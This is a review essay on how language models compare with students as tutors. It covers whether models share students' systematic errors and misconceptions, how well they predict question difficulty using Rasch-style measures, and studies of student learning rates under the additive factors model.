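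However, time alone is a poor guide to whether an attempt will succeed. Across all the grid puzzles, people's failed and successful attempts differed in length by only a tenth of a standard deviation, because easy puzzles are both quicker and more often solved. It is more useful to know what the student did in that time. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. A student who stops after little work may need encouragement to continue, while one who has tried many things probably needs a new idea.

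Unusually long working from a model can be a sign that its answer is wrong, especially if the working is hesitant or repetitive. On the grid puzzles, failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful attempts of similar length, and on relational reasoning, failed attempts were more repetitive. *How AI agents search* (2026) found that wrong answers from programs that look up information also tended to come with longer and more repetitive working. The effects were generally small, though, and did not appear in every setup.

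The best models now rarely fail on ordinary coursework, so a long trace on a homework question will usually mean only that the question takes many steps. Length is more informative when a model writes far more than it usually does on the same question. In that case, a tutoring program could solve the question again with a different method before showing the student an answer, although none of these studies tested whether that would catch more mistakes.

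## Whether models make the same mistakes as students

Hesitant working can warn a tutor that an answer is wrong, but the answer often shows more about why. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, concluded from children's arithmetic that students are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. A teacher who recognises the faulty procedure can correct it directly. If models made the same mistakes for the same reasons, their own errors might help them recognise a student's, so researchers have compared models' and students' wrong answers.

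### Faulty rules in arithmetic

A common mistake in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. For 81 − 38, a student who does this calculates 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 − 3 = 5, and writes 57 instead of 43. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call errors systematic when some procedure would produce them, and they call the faulty procedure a bug. A bug has to predict every digit of a student's answers across a whole test, so it is easy to tell from a slip, where the student does something unintended.

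Brown and VanLehn argue that many bugs begin when a student reaches a step they cannot carry out. A student who has not learned to borrow gets stuck at 1 − 8 and improvises. Swapping the digits gives 57 and writing 0 in that column gives 50, so the same gap in knowledge can produce different wrong answers. The theory predicted many of the bugs found in several thousand students' tests, but also some that no student had shown.

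A teacher who sees only the final answer can easily misjudge the cause of a mistake. Brown and colleagues describe a student who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the 1 he should have carried and left out the units digit. He added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191, because 5 + 8 and 9 + 8 each became 1. The numbers came from a word problem that he had understood correctly, but his teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic.

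Different bugs can also produce the same wrong answers. In a game that Brown and colleagues wrote, a computer plays a student with a hidden bug and teachers try to identify it. One team of teachers saw the answers 17 + 5 = 13, 18 + 6 = 15 and 43 + 79 = 23. They decided that the student was adding the carried digit to the units digit, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 3. That rule fits all three answers but gives 51 for 21 + 39. The computer answered 15, because it was adding up all the digits. Likewise, a model and a student may reach the same wrong answer in different ways.

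### Early physics tests

The first tests of chatbots suggested that they shared some of students' misconceptions. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory, and it got 18 of the 30 questions right. Several of its errors were typical of beginners, such as the assumption that a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, whatever its earlier motion. West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, found that by some measures ChatGPT 3.5 could match or exceed the median student who had taken a semester of physics, though its performance was uneven.

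Those models are now obsolete, and Kortemeyer ran the inventory only once. He noted that some errors resembled students' but did not count how often ChatGPT chose the wrong option that most students choose.

### Comparing thousands of wrong answers

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the answers of language models and students on 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, including mathematics, biology and the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them were right. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families, had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any working. The researchers showed each model a question with its options and recorded the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D.

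The first analysis compared the models' probabilities for the three distractors with the shares of students who chose each one. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 for the five models in the main comparison. The models therefore tended to assign higher probabilities to distractors that more students chose, but the correlations are too weak to predict students' choices on a particular question.

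When a model answered wrongly, it chose the wrong answer most popular with students 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong answer at random. The smallest Qwen model did so in 52% of its 1,781 errors, and the largest in 59% of its 435.

Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit for choosing a less popular distractor, using an alignment score:

α = (share of students who chose the model's wrong option) / (share who chose the most popular wrong option)

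Suppose 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, all of them wrong. A model that chooses B scores 1, one that chooses C scores 20/30 = 0.67, and one that chooses D scores 15/30 = 0.5. A model picking at random among these three would average 0.72, so the scale is less demanding than it looks. The models in the study averaged between 0.73 and 0.80. Random picking would have averaged roughly 0.6 across the whole set, as estimated from the published figures, so the models did better than chance, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

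Students do not all make the same mistake either. In the example, 65% of students are wrong and 30% choose B, the most common wrong answer, so only 46% of the students who are wrong choose B. A model that chose B in half of its wrong answers would be about as typical as a randomly chosen student who got the question wrong. By this measure, models and students seem to match fairly closely, at least on average.

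However, the match depended on how the models answered. In a second version, the researchers showed a model only the question and measured the probability it gave to the text of each option separately. Only 39% to 44% of the models' errors then matched the students' favourite distractor. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first version is closer to how students answer, since students compare options side by side. Some distractors may also look better beside the others, and so attract models and students who have not worked the problem out. A model that had made the students' mistake while solving the problem should give the resulting answer a high probability even without seeing the options, although the wording of an answer also affects its probability.

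Telling models to answer as students does not guarantee a closer match. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated whole classes of students on 631 questions from a national mathematics test in the United States. The simulated class and the real students had the same most common wrong answer on about 31% to 47% of questions. A four-option question has only three wrong options, so 33% is a fairer baseline for chance than the 25% given in the paper. By that baseline, the lowest of these results is no better than chance.

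### A relativity test the models had not seen

Tufino and colleagues found much less agreement on their unpublished test of 21 questions about relative motion. All three models beat the students' average of 62%. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, 73%.

The researchers marked each of the 1,890 responses on whether it described the picture correctly, whether it applied the right physics, and whether the chosen option followed from the reasoning. A model could misread a diagram and still be marked correct on the physics. Most failures were visual, and all of Gemini 3 Flash's were. GPT-5.2 also made other kinds of error. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, it argued in 12 of its 30 runs that the bob would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option.

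GPT-5.2 missed the drone question every time, repeatedly giving the same wrong answer because of a visual error. In the question, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. Students have to say whether Alice sees the drone move faster than Roberto does, slower or at the same speed, or whether this is impossible to determine. If the drone crosses at 4 m/s and the boat moves along the river at 3 m/s, Alice sees the drone move at √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s. She sees it move faster than Roberto does whatever the two speeds are, because the drone and the boat move at right angles.

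GPT-5.2 misread the drone's path as running partly along the river. If it did, the drone could seem faster or slower to Alice depending on the two speeds, and "impossible to determine" would be correct. The model gave that answer in all 30 runs. Students were right 84% of the time. Their most common mistake, made by 9%, was to say that the speeds were equal, as someone would if they ignored the boat's motion.

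GPT-4o also often repeats the same wrong answer. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, showed it screenshots of physics concept inventories three times each. When all three answers to a question were wrong, they were identical 53% of the time, compared with about 6% if the model had picked at random among four wrong options.

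The models' repeated errors on the relativity test seldom matched the students' most common ones. Tufino and colleagues list the most common wrong option on each question for each model and for the students. In 20 cases, a model missed a question at least once, and its most common wrong option matched the students' in only 7. In 8 of these cases the model was wrong in more than half its runs, and its most common wrong option never matched the students'.

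Tufino and colleagues also stress that models concentrate on one option while students spread their answers more widely. This is weaker evidence of a difference, because each model's runs all come from a single solver, and a single student with a subtraction bug would also repeat the same wrong answer. Their statistical test of the spread also included correct answers, so a model that was always right counted as highly concentrated.

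### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Liu and colleagues | Tufino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,202 in six subjects | 21 on relative motion |
| Form | Text | Screenshots, many with hand-drawn diagrams |
| Models | Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Working | None | Description of the picture, then the physics |
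| Earlier exposure to the questions | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Model's wrong option was the students' favourite | 49% to 59% of errors | 7 of 20 cases |

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. If models chose the students' favourite half the time, 20 independent cases would produce 7 or fewer matches about 13% of the time. The actual cases are also not independent, because several models missed the same questions. The eight more serious failures are harder to explain by chance, although they come from only five questions.

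Differences in model strength do not explain the conflict by themselves. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones generally matched students more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option more often than expected by chance, especially if both were accurate overall. The results for different models in Liu and colleagues' study are therefore not fully independent evidence that models make the same mistakes as students.

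The evidence that diagrams matter is better. Liu and colleagues' models could read only text. When Kortemeyer and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it correctly answered 81% of text-only questions and 79% of those with an unnecessary picture, but only 49% of those that required reading the picture. They note that students do not usually have this difficulty. Test writers design distractors to attract students with particular misconceptions, so there is little reason to expect a model that misreads the diagram to choose the same wrong answer as those students. In the relativity test, the errors on four of the five questions behind the serious failures were mainly visual.

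The fifth was about orbital motion. GPT-5.2 read the picture correctly but got the physics wrong in 17 runs, choosing an option that students rarely pick. On the pendulum question, its errors were also in the physics, and the wrong option it chose most often was again not the one students choose most often. Misreading diagrams therefore explains much of the mismatch, but not all of it.

Studies that compare only wrong answers leave out questions where models avoid the students' most common mistake. On one question in the relativity test, 40% of students chose the same wrong option and only 30% chose the right one, but all three models were right in every run. The mistakes a model makes also depend on whether its reasoning mode is on. Turning it on for GPT-5.2 corrected most of the physics errors on the pendulum question, where accuracy rose from 60% to 100%, and on the orbital one, where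 it rose from 43% to over 90%. It did not fix the misread diagram on the drone question, where accuracy reached no more than 13%.

A newer version of a model may also make different mistakes. On another question, Gemini 3 Pro chose the same wrong option in 87% of its runs, but its successor got that question right every time. On the drone question, the successor did worse, answering correctly 17% of the time compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also changed some settings, so the new version may not be the only cause of these differences. A list of a model's typical mistakes could go out of date within months.

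Another possible explanation is that the models had already seen the test material. Liu and colleagues took their questions from established educational platforms, and the models may have trained on some of them or on discussions of common mistakes. That could make the models more likely to choose the wrong answers that students choose most often, although a model that had seen a question with its answer would be more likely to get it right. The study did not test for earlier exposure, so it neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

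A clearer test would be to give the same model two versions of each question, one with the diagram and one with an accurate description in words. If diagrams cause the mismatch, the errors the model still makes on the second version should more often match the wrong answers that students choose most.

### Information about misconceptions inside models

A model may contain information about a student's likely mistake without making the mistake itself. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict which of 23 mathematical misconceptions a question involved, using only the internal activity of six small models. The classifiers were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the most common misconception. They did nearly as well when the models had read the question but not the answer options.

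Kavuri and colleagues point out that this does not show the models use the information. The classifiers may also have relied partly on the topic, since a question about fractions makes some misconceptions much more likely than others. Predicting typical mistakes would still be useful in a tutor, even one that never made them.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A faulty rule can still produce a right answer. A student who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger gets 88 − 35 = 53 right, because neither column needs borrowing. A tutor who marks only the answer would move on, and the student would have no reason to doubt the rule.

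In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied such cases in real students' explanations from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. They found that models tended to miss misconceptions when the final answer was right. A leading language model detected 84% of these misconceptions, and a smaller model trained for the task detected 57%. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the failures, and in both, faulty reasoning happened to give the right number.

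A system that is more sensitive to hidden misconceptions may also wrongly flag more students who have none. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested three models on 61 correct answers that hid a misconception and 2,221 that came from sound reasoning. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Hidden misconceptions detected (of 61) | Sound answers flagged by mistake (of 2,221) | Share of flags that were right |
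|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained for the task | 35 | About 16 | About 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | About 198 | About 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | About 400 | About 11% |

Gemma 4 26B found the most misconceptions, but roughly eight of every nine students it flagged had reasoned correctly. The differences in detection are uncertain because there were only 61 hidden misconceptions, but the differences in false alarms are large and are based on many more answers. The two larger models could also mark an answer as needing clarification, which seems a better response to a doubtful case than telling the student they have misunderstood. A tutor could ask the student to explain one step.

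Models can also give students right answers with wrong explanations. Tufino and colleagues checked the working behind correct answers as well as wrong ones. On a question about liquid in a container sliding down a smooth slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the picture wrongly in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right option every time, because its misreading affected only one of the wrong options. A student who asked it to explain the answer could be misled, and the correct answer would make the explanation seem more trustworthy.

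A teacher can uncover faulty reasoning by choosing a problem on which it leads to a wrong answer. A student who has just solved 88 − 35 could try 81 − 38, where subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 57 instead of 43. With a model, the teacher could redraw the diagram so that the suspected misreading would change which option the model chose.

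## What is hard for students and what is hard for models

A teacher who picks a problem to expose a faulty rule also has to judge whether the student can manage the rest of it. A model could help with that judgement if it failed on the same questions as students, because its errors would show which questions are hard. Even if it fails on different ones, it might predict which questions students will find hard, just as a teacher can know that children struggle with fractions without struggling with them too.

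### The Rasch model

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of students who get a question right, but a strong class makes every question look easy. The Rasch model separates the two influences by giving each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty β on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Take two students and two questions:

| | Easy question (β = −1) | Hard question (β = 1) |
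|---|---|---|
| Maya (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% |
| Tom (θ = −1) | 50% | 12% |

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so Tom has the same chance on the easy question as Maya has on the hard one. Nobody knows θ or β beforehand, so software estimates them by finding the values that best explain a record of right and wrong answers.

The statistical model assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If different questions are hard for students and language models, a single scale will not fit both, so researchers estimate difficulty separately for each group and compare the results. These estimates also require some wrong answers.

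### Predicting difficulty on four exams

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on questions from four exams, using difficulties measured with real test-takers. (This is a different team from the two led by Li in earlier sections.) They showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how hard it was. The table gives rank correlations between the models' predictions and the real difficulties, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column uses the models' own errors instead of their predictions.

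| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Models' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 solves problems better than GPT-4.1, but it predicted difficulty less well on every exam except the medical one. Being good at the subject still helps up to a point. Llama 2 7B, which got only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions right, averaged 0.04 across the four exams, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for GPT-5.

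Li, Chen and colleagues also report that the models' predictions agreed more with each other than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models. Averaging several models cannot remove an error they share. On SAT mathematics, combining the 14 best predictors still raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical exam the result got worse as soon as the researchers added weaker models to the best one. Both results are optimistic, because the researchers ranked the predictors on the same questions they used to test the combinations.

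### Questions that defeat students but not models

For the last column, the researchers treated the 21 models as a class taking the exams and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for that class. These estimates matched the questions' difficulty for students less well than GPT-4.1's predictions did on all four exams, but about as well as the average model's predictions.

The mismatch arises partly because the models made so few errors. At least nine in ten models were right on 76% of the medical questions, and on 70% of the third that students found hardest. That leaves too few errors to rank the questions usefully by how hard they are for models. On the other exams, 22% to 32% of the hardest third were this easy for models.

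Questions that were easy for students were rarely hard for the models. On any exam, most of the models got wrong at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for students. This may be partly because the researchers removed reading questions that depended on a figure. Models can misread a diagram and fail a question that students find easy, as GPT-5.2 did on the drone question.

The researchers also checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong. In pairs of one question a model missed and one it solved, the model had rated the missed question harder about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that models cannot foresee their own errors, but this test is indirect. They asked the models to rate each question's difficulty with the answer in view, not to predict whether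 they would get it right. A model that perfectly predicted which questions students find hard would also do badly on this test if it got different questions wrong.

### Too easy, or in the wrong order

Predictions of difficulty can be wrong in level, by making all the questions look too easy, or in order, by ranking them badly. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label questions from a college-admission reading and writing test as easy, medium or hard, and found that newer models severely underestimated the level of difficulty. Of 65 hard questions, GPT-5.4 labelled 3 as hard and 37 as easy, while GPT-4.1, at its best setting, labelled 28 as hard. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 50% at minimal reasoning effort to about 40% at high effort.

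GPT-5.4's labels still had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the real ones, so they partly matched the real order. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about a thousand labelled questions, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on the main measure of agreement (0.63 against 0.58, where 1 is perfect) but put slightly fewer questions in the right category. With only 217 test questions, the two were about equally good. This study shares authors, and apparently questions, with that of Li, Chen and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results.

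In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models from 2024 and 2025 rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, the Brazilian national exam that millions of students take each year. All ten underestimated difficulty, most by about 1 point on a ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about 3. Adding a fixed amount to every rating reduced o3's typical error from 3.5 points to 1.8. But this correction cannot change how a model ranks the questions, and the highest rank correlation between any model's ratings and the actual difficulty was 0.37.

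The size of the error can also be misleading on its own. Predicting the average difficulty for every question would have produced a typical error of 1.2 points, smaller than any model's error before correction, but it would be useless for choosing between two questions.

The models worked from English translations and written descriptions of the pictures, which probably made them somewhat less accurate. In mathematics, students found questions with pictures easier than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about the same. Telling a model the students' country changed its average rating by only about a third of a point between countries. For three of the four models tested, these changes did not follow the countries' results in international reading tests.

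### Imagining students who get things wrong

Strong models usually still find problems easy when told to answer as a weak student. When Li, Chen and colleagues gave models this instruction, accuracy usually changed by about a percentage point or less. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT mathematics fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%.

Predicting difficulty from the viewpoint of a weak, average or strong student helped some models and hurt others. Averaging the predictions from all these viewpoints was more reliable, raising the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li, Chen and colleagues think that averaging cancelled random variation and that the models had not really imagined the students. That may not fully explain GPT-5's improvement, because Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that the weak student's viewpoint alone raised its correlation on the reading test from 0.38 to 0.50.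 They also found that GPT-5 then began to correctly label some questions as hard.

*Take Out Your Calculators* had more success by simulating classes of students answering the questions. Each class had 300 students at four levels of attainment, each with an official description of what students at that level can do. The predicted difficulty of a question was the share of the class that answered it correctly. Correlations with real American students' results reached 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. When the researchers asked models directly what share of students would succeed, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14.

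Those top figures are averages of three models that the researchers apparently picked for doing well on the same questions. Averaging all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74, still far better than asking directly, even though these classes were poor at predicting students' wrong answers.

Models that were weaker at mathematics often produced more realistic classes. Gemma 2 27B, which solved 74% of the questions itself, reached 0.78 in grade 12, while Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93%, reached 0.51. Models that rarely make mistakes have trouble producing believable ones. But Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% and reached only 0.44, so being weaker at mathematics is not enough to make a model's classes realistic.

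In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) were more specific about what each imagined student lacked. They divided fraction subtraction into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones the student had. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. A student who cannot borrow should get 4⅓ − 1⅔ wrong but may still get 4⅔ − 1⅓ right. More students should therefore get a question wrong if it needs more skills, or skills that fewer students have.

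Without student profiles, the question difficulties obtained from Gemini 3.0 Flash in reasoning mode had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those measured on 536 real students. Randomly chosen profiles raised the correlation to 0.86, and profiles in the same proportions as among the real students raised it to 0.90. This is a large gain for a strong model, but the test covered only 15 questions on one narrow topic, and two Qwen models gained little or nothing. The method also requires someone to work out which skills the topic requires, which is harder for an essay question or an unfamiliar physics problem.

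### The expert blind spot

Teachers also misjudge what students find hard. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, compared teachers' expectations with students' results on problems like this one, in three forms:

- **Story:** Ted multiplied his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, added $66 in tips and found he had earned $81.90. What was his wage?
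- **Words:** Starting with some number, I multiply it by 6, add 66 and get 81.90. What was the number?
- **Equation:** x × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

Of 76 high-school students who had studied algebra, 59% solved the story form, 54% the word form and only 37% the equation. A year later, the order of difficulty was the same for 171 other students. Most of the 67 teachers who ranked such problems expected the equation to be easier than the other two. Younger children generally find a sum harder inside a story, but many of these students avoided the algebra by working backwards from the story, taking 66 from 81.90 to get 15.90 and dividing by 6 to get $2.65. Informal methods like this succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for manipulating symbols.

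*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) attributes such misjudgements to expertise. Experts have little memory of their well-practised steps, so they overlook what a beginner still has to do deliberately. In the paper's data, middle-school teachers had studied less mathematics than high-school teachers, but their ranking of the problem types was close to the ranking based on students' results (a correlation of 0.73). The high-school teachers' ranking was unrelated to the results. Among the 48 trainee teachers in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, those more advanced in mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems.

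Expertise may not be the only cause. The teachers' ranking in the 2000 study matched the order of topics in their textbooks (0.87) more closely than it matched students' results (0.61), so they may have learned it from the books. The match with students' results also shows that teachers were right about much of what makes a problem hard. They knew, for instance, that finding a starting number is harder than finding a result.

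Li, Chen and colleagues describe models as having a similar "curse of knowledge". The resemblance is clearest in the overall level of the difficulty ratings, since GPT-5.4 called almost everything easy and GPT-4.1 did not. It is weaker in other respects. The high-school teachers misjudged one recognisable kind of problem, whereas models underrate the difficulty of nearly everything and also rank questions poorly. The weakest models are among the worst predictors, so knowledge seems to hinder prediction only beyond a certain level. Models' difficulty ratings also barely matched their own errors, although the two should match closely if models judged students by their own experience.

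The cause is probably different too, because an expert has forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, while a model never learned the subject the way a student does. The correlations can't show whether teachers or models predict difficulty better, because the teachers ranked a few types of problem and the models ranked hundreds of separate questions. A fair comparison would have both rate the same questions. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert judges' ratings agreed only moderately with measured difficulty.

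### What a tutor loses

A tutor that misjudges difficulty can also misjudge the student. Suppose a student of ability 0 attempts a question of difficulty 1, which the tutor has rated −1. The tutor expects a 73% chance of success, but the real chance is 27%. If the student fails, the tutor may underestimate the student's ability and return to material the student already knows.

Putting problems in the wrong order can also keep students from ones they could solve. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) describe a survey of 105 teachers in which more agreed than disagreed that students should master equations before seeing the same problems in words. A tutor that followed this rule would withhold Ted's wage problem from students who could solve it by working backwards, and would first drill them on equations, the form they found hardest.

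A tutor's explanations may also assume too much knowledge. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), which examined tutoring for Nepal's school curriculum, describes the risk that such explanations are correct but the learner can't follow them. A tutor that treats Ted's equation as trivial might go straight to x = 2.65 without explaining why it subtracted 66 first.

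A tutoring program can replace its guess about a question's difficulty with a measured value once enough students have answered it. The risk of misjudging difficulty is greatest for questions the model has just written, because the model chooses the difficulty and no student has tried them yet.

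## How students and models learn from practice

Practice makes a question easier for a student. The Rasch model leaves this out, since it gives each student a single ability. To follow students as they improve, researchers add a term for practice and fit the extended model to records from tutoring programs, which store every attempt in order.

### The additive factors model

The additive factors model predicts whether a student will get a step right on the first try. Its simplest form is

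ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ + β + δT

The left side is the log-odds of a correct step, where p is the chance of getting it right. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. On the right, θ is the student's starting level, β is how easy the skill is, δ is the learning rate, and T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. Most recent studies let δ vary between students and between skills.

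Suppose Leo and Nadia practise a skill with β = 0.65 and δ = 0.09. Leo's starting level is −0.45 and Nadia's is 0.45, so their log-odds begin at 0.20 and 1.10.

| Earlier practice opportunities | Leo's log-odds | Leo's chance | Nadia's log-odds | Nadia's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 55% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 66% | 1.55 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 75% | 2.00 | 88% |
| 14 | 1.46 | 81% | 2.36 | 91% |

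Leo needs 10 opportunities to reach the level where Nadia started. If the tutor counts 80% as mastery, Nadia reaches it after 4 opportunities and Leo after 14, even though they learn at the same rate.

### How similar students' learning rates are

Real students look much like Leo and Nadia, according to *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, which Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2023. They fitted the additive factors model to 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The data covered 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, language and computer science.

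*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz et al., 2026) reports that the typical student began at about 65% correct, gained 0.09 log-odds per practice opportunity and needed about 7 opportunities to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 opportunities, and those at the 75th needed about 4. For learning rate, students at the 25th percentile needed 8 and those at the 75th needed 7.

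Koedinger concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* explains that the finding applies to favourable conditions, in which students answer questions actively and get immediate feedback. Nobody knows why students learn at such similar rates. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) mentions one untested proposal, that students who know less about a topic make up for it with different general knowledge.

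Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern in other data, covering six mathematics topics and over 15,000 students. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, found it among 7,161 users of their company's app, where language models write the exercises. For the middle half of those students, the number of practice opportunities needed to reach 80% ranged from 3 to 12 depending on starting knowledge, but only from 7 to 8 depending on learning rate.

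Lee and colleagues challenge the claim about learning rates. The additive factors model fits a straight line to each student's log-odds, but real learning curves flatten. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, average accuracy at recognising a pitch rose from 65.6% on the first practice to 70.4% on the fifth, but only to 72.7% by the thirtieth. The gain per practice was about 0.055 log-odds up to the fifth practice and less than 0.005 after it. A line through thirty attempts mostly reflects the flat part, where quick and slow learners may look alike.

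Long practice records also strongly affect estimates of how much students' learning rates differ. In one online course, 16% of the records (each covering one student's practice of one skill) had more than ten attempts, but those records supplied 80% of the data. When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts in each record, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across 20 datasets, while the estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed.

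They also analysed short and long records separately in nine datasets, and learning rates varied more in the short records in all nine. The difference was large in a high-school geometry tutor. Based on the short records, a student who learns one standard deviation faster than average would need two or three opportunities to rise from 65% to 80%, and one who learns one standard deviation slower would need seven or eight. Based on the long records, the same students would need about eight and twelve.

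Neither set of records gives the true spread. Many tutoring programs stop giving practice once a student succeeds, so quick learners tend to leave short records and struggling students long ones. Lee and colleagues do not establish how much of their result comes from this and how much from the flattening of the curves. The replications are open to the same objection because they fit the same kind of straight line.

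In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak raises the separate problem that the learning rate leaves out whatever students learn from the lesson before they start practising. If Leo and Nadia knew equally little before the same lecture, and Nadia left it with her head start of 0.90, most people would call her the faster learner. But the formula would count what she gained from the lecture only as a higher starting point.

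The evidence that students start with very different amounts of knowledge is therefore strong, and much stronger than the evidence that they learn at nearly the same speed. The safer approach for a tutor is to find out what a student already knows, and to expect a student who starts out knowing less to need more practice.

### Four ways a model can improve

A student uses the same brain to learn from lessons, exercises and examples, and can retain something from each. A language model can improve in four ways, only three of which change its parameters.

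| Way of learning | What it changes | How much material it takes | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Parameters | Up to trillions of words | Lasts |
| Training on problems with checkable answers | Parameters | Often thousands of problems, with many attempts at each | Lasts |
| Further training on examples | Parameters | A few hundred examples can be enough for a narrow skill | Lasts, unless later training overwrites it |
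| Examples in the prompt | Only the network's activity while it processes the text | A handful | Gone, unless the same text is in the next prompt |

Of the four, training on checkable problems is the most like doing exercises with an answer key. In both cases the solver makes an attempt, gets feedback on whether it worked and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded. But a student in a tutoring program usually gets feedback on each step, along with hints and another try. The program that marks a model's attempts often checks only the final answer, so the useful steps have to be identified by comparing many attempts.

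Further training on examples can quickly improve a language model at a narrow skill, as 450 worked solutions did in the transfer experiments by Goudarzi and colleagues. No teacher would assign that many to teach one method, but a student who has seen the method only a few times may not transfer it to new problems at all.

A model needs the least material when it learns from examples in the prompt. Given "strawberry → red" and "banana → yellow", a model will usually continue "plum" with "purple". Researchers call this in-context learning. It is fast because earlier training has taught the model to pick up patterns from examples, much as an experienced player learns a new board game quickly. Chatbots that seem to remember a student from one week to the next typically save notes and add them to later prompts.

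### How much language a child and a model need

Models and people differ most clearly in how much language they learn from. Children hear roughly 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for a person of college age. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, trained on about 9 trillion tokens, roughly 26,000 times that estimate. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need 821,250 years to hear that much.

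These ratios exaggerate the difference in some ways. Llama also used its text to learn programming, law and dozens of other subjects that no three-year-old knows. Children hear words while looking at the things the words refer to, so a child may learn more from a word than a model does from a token.

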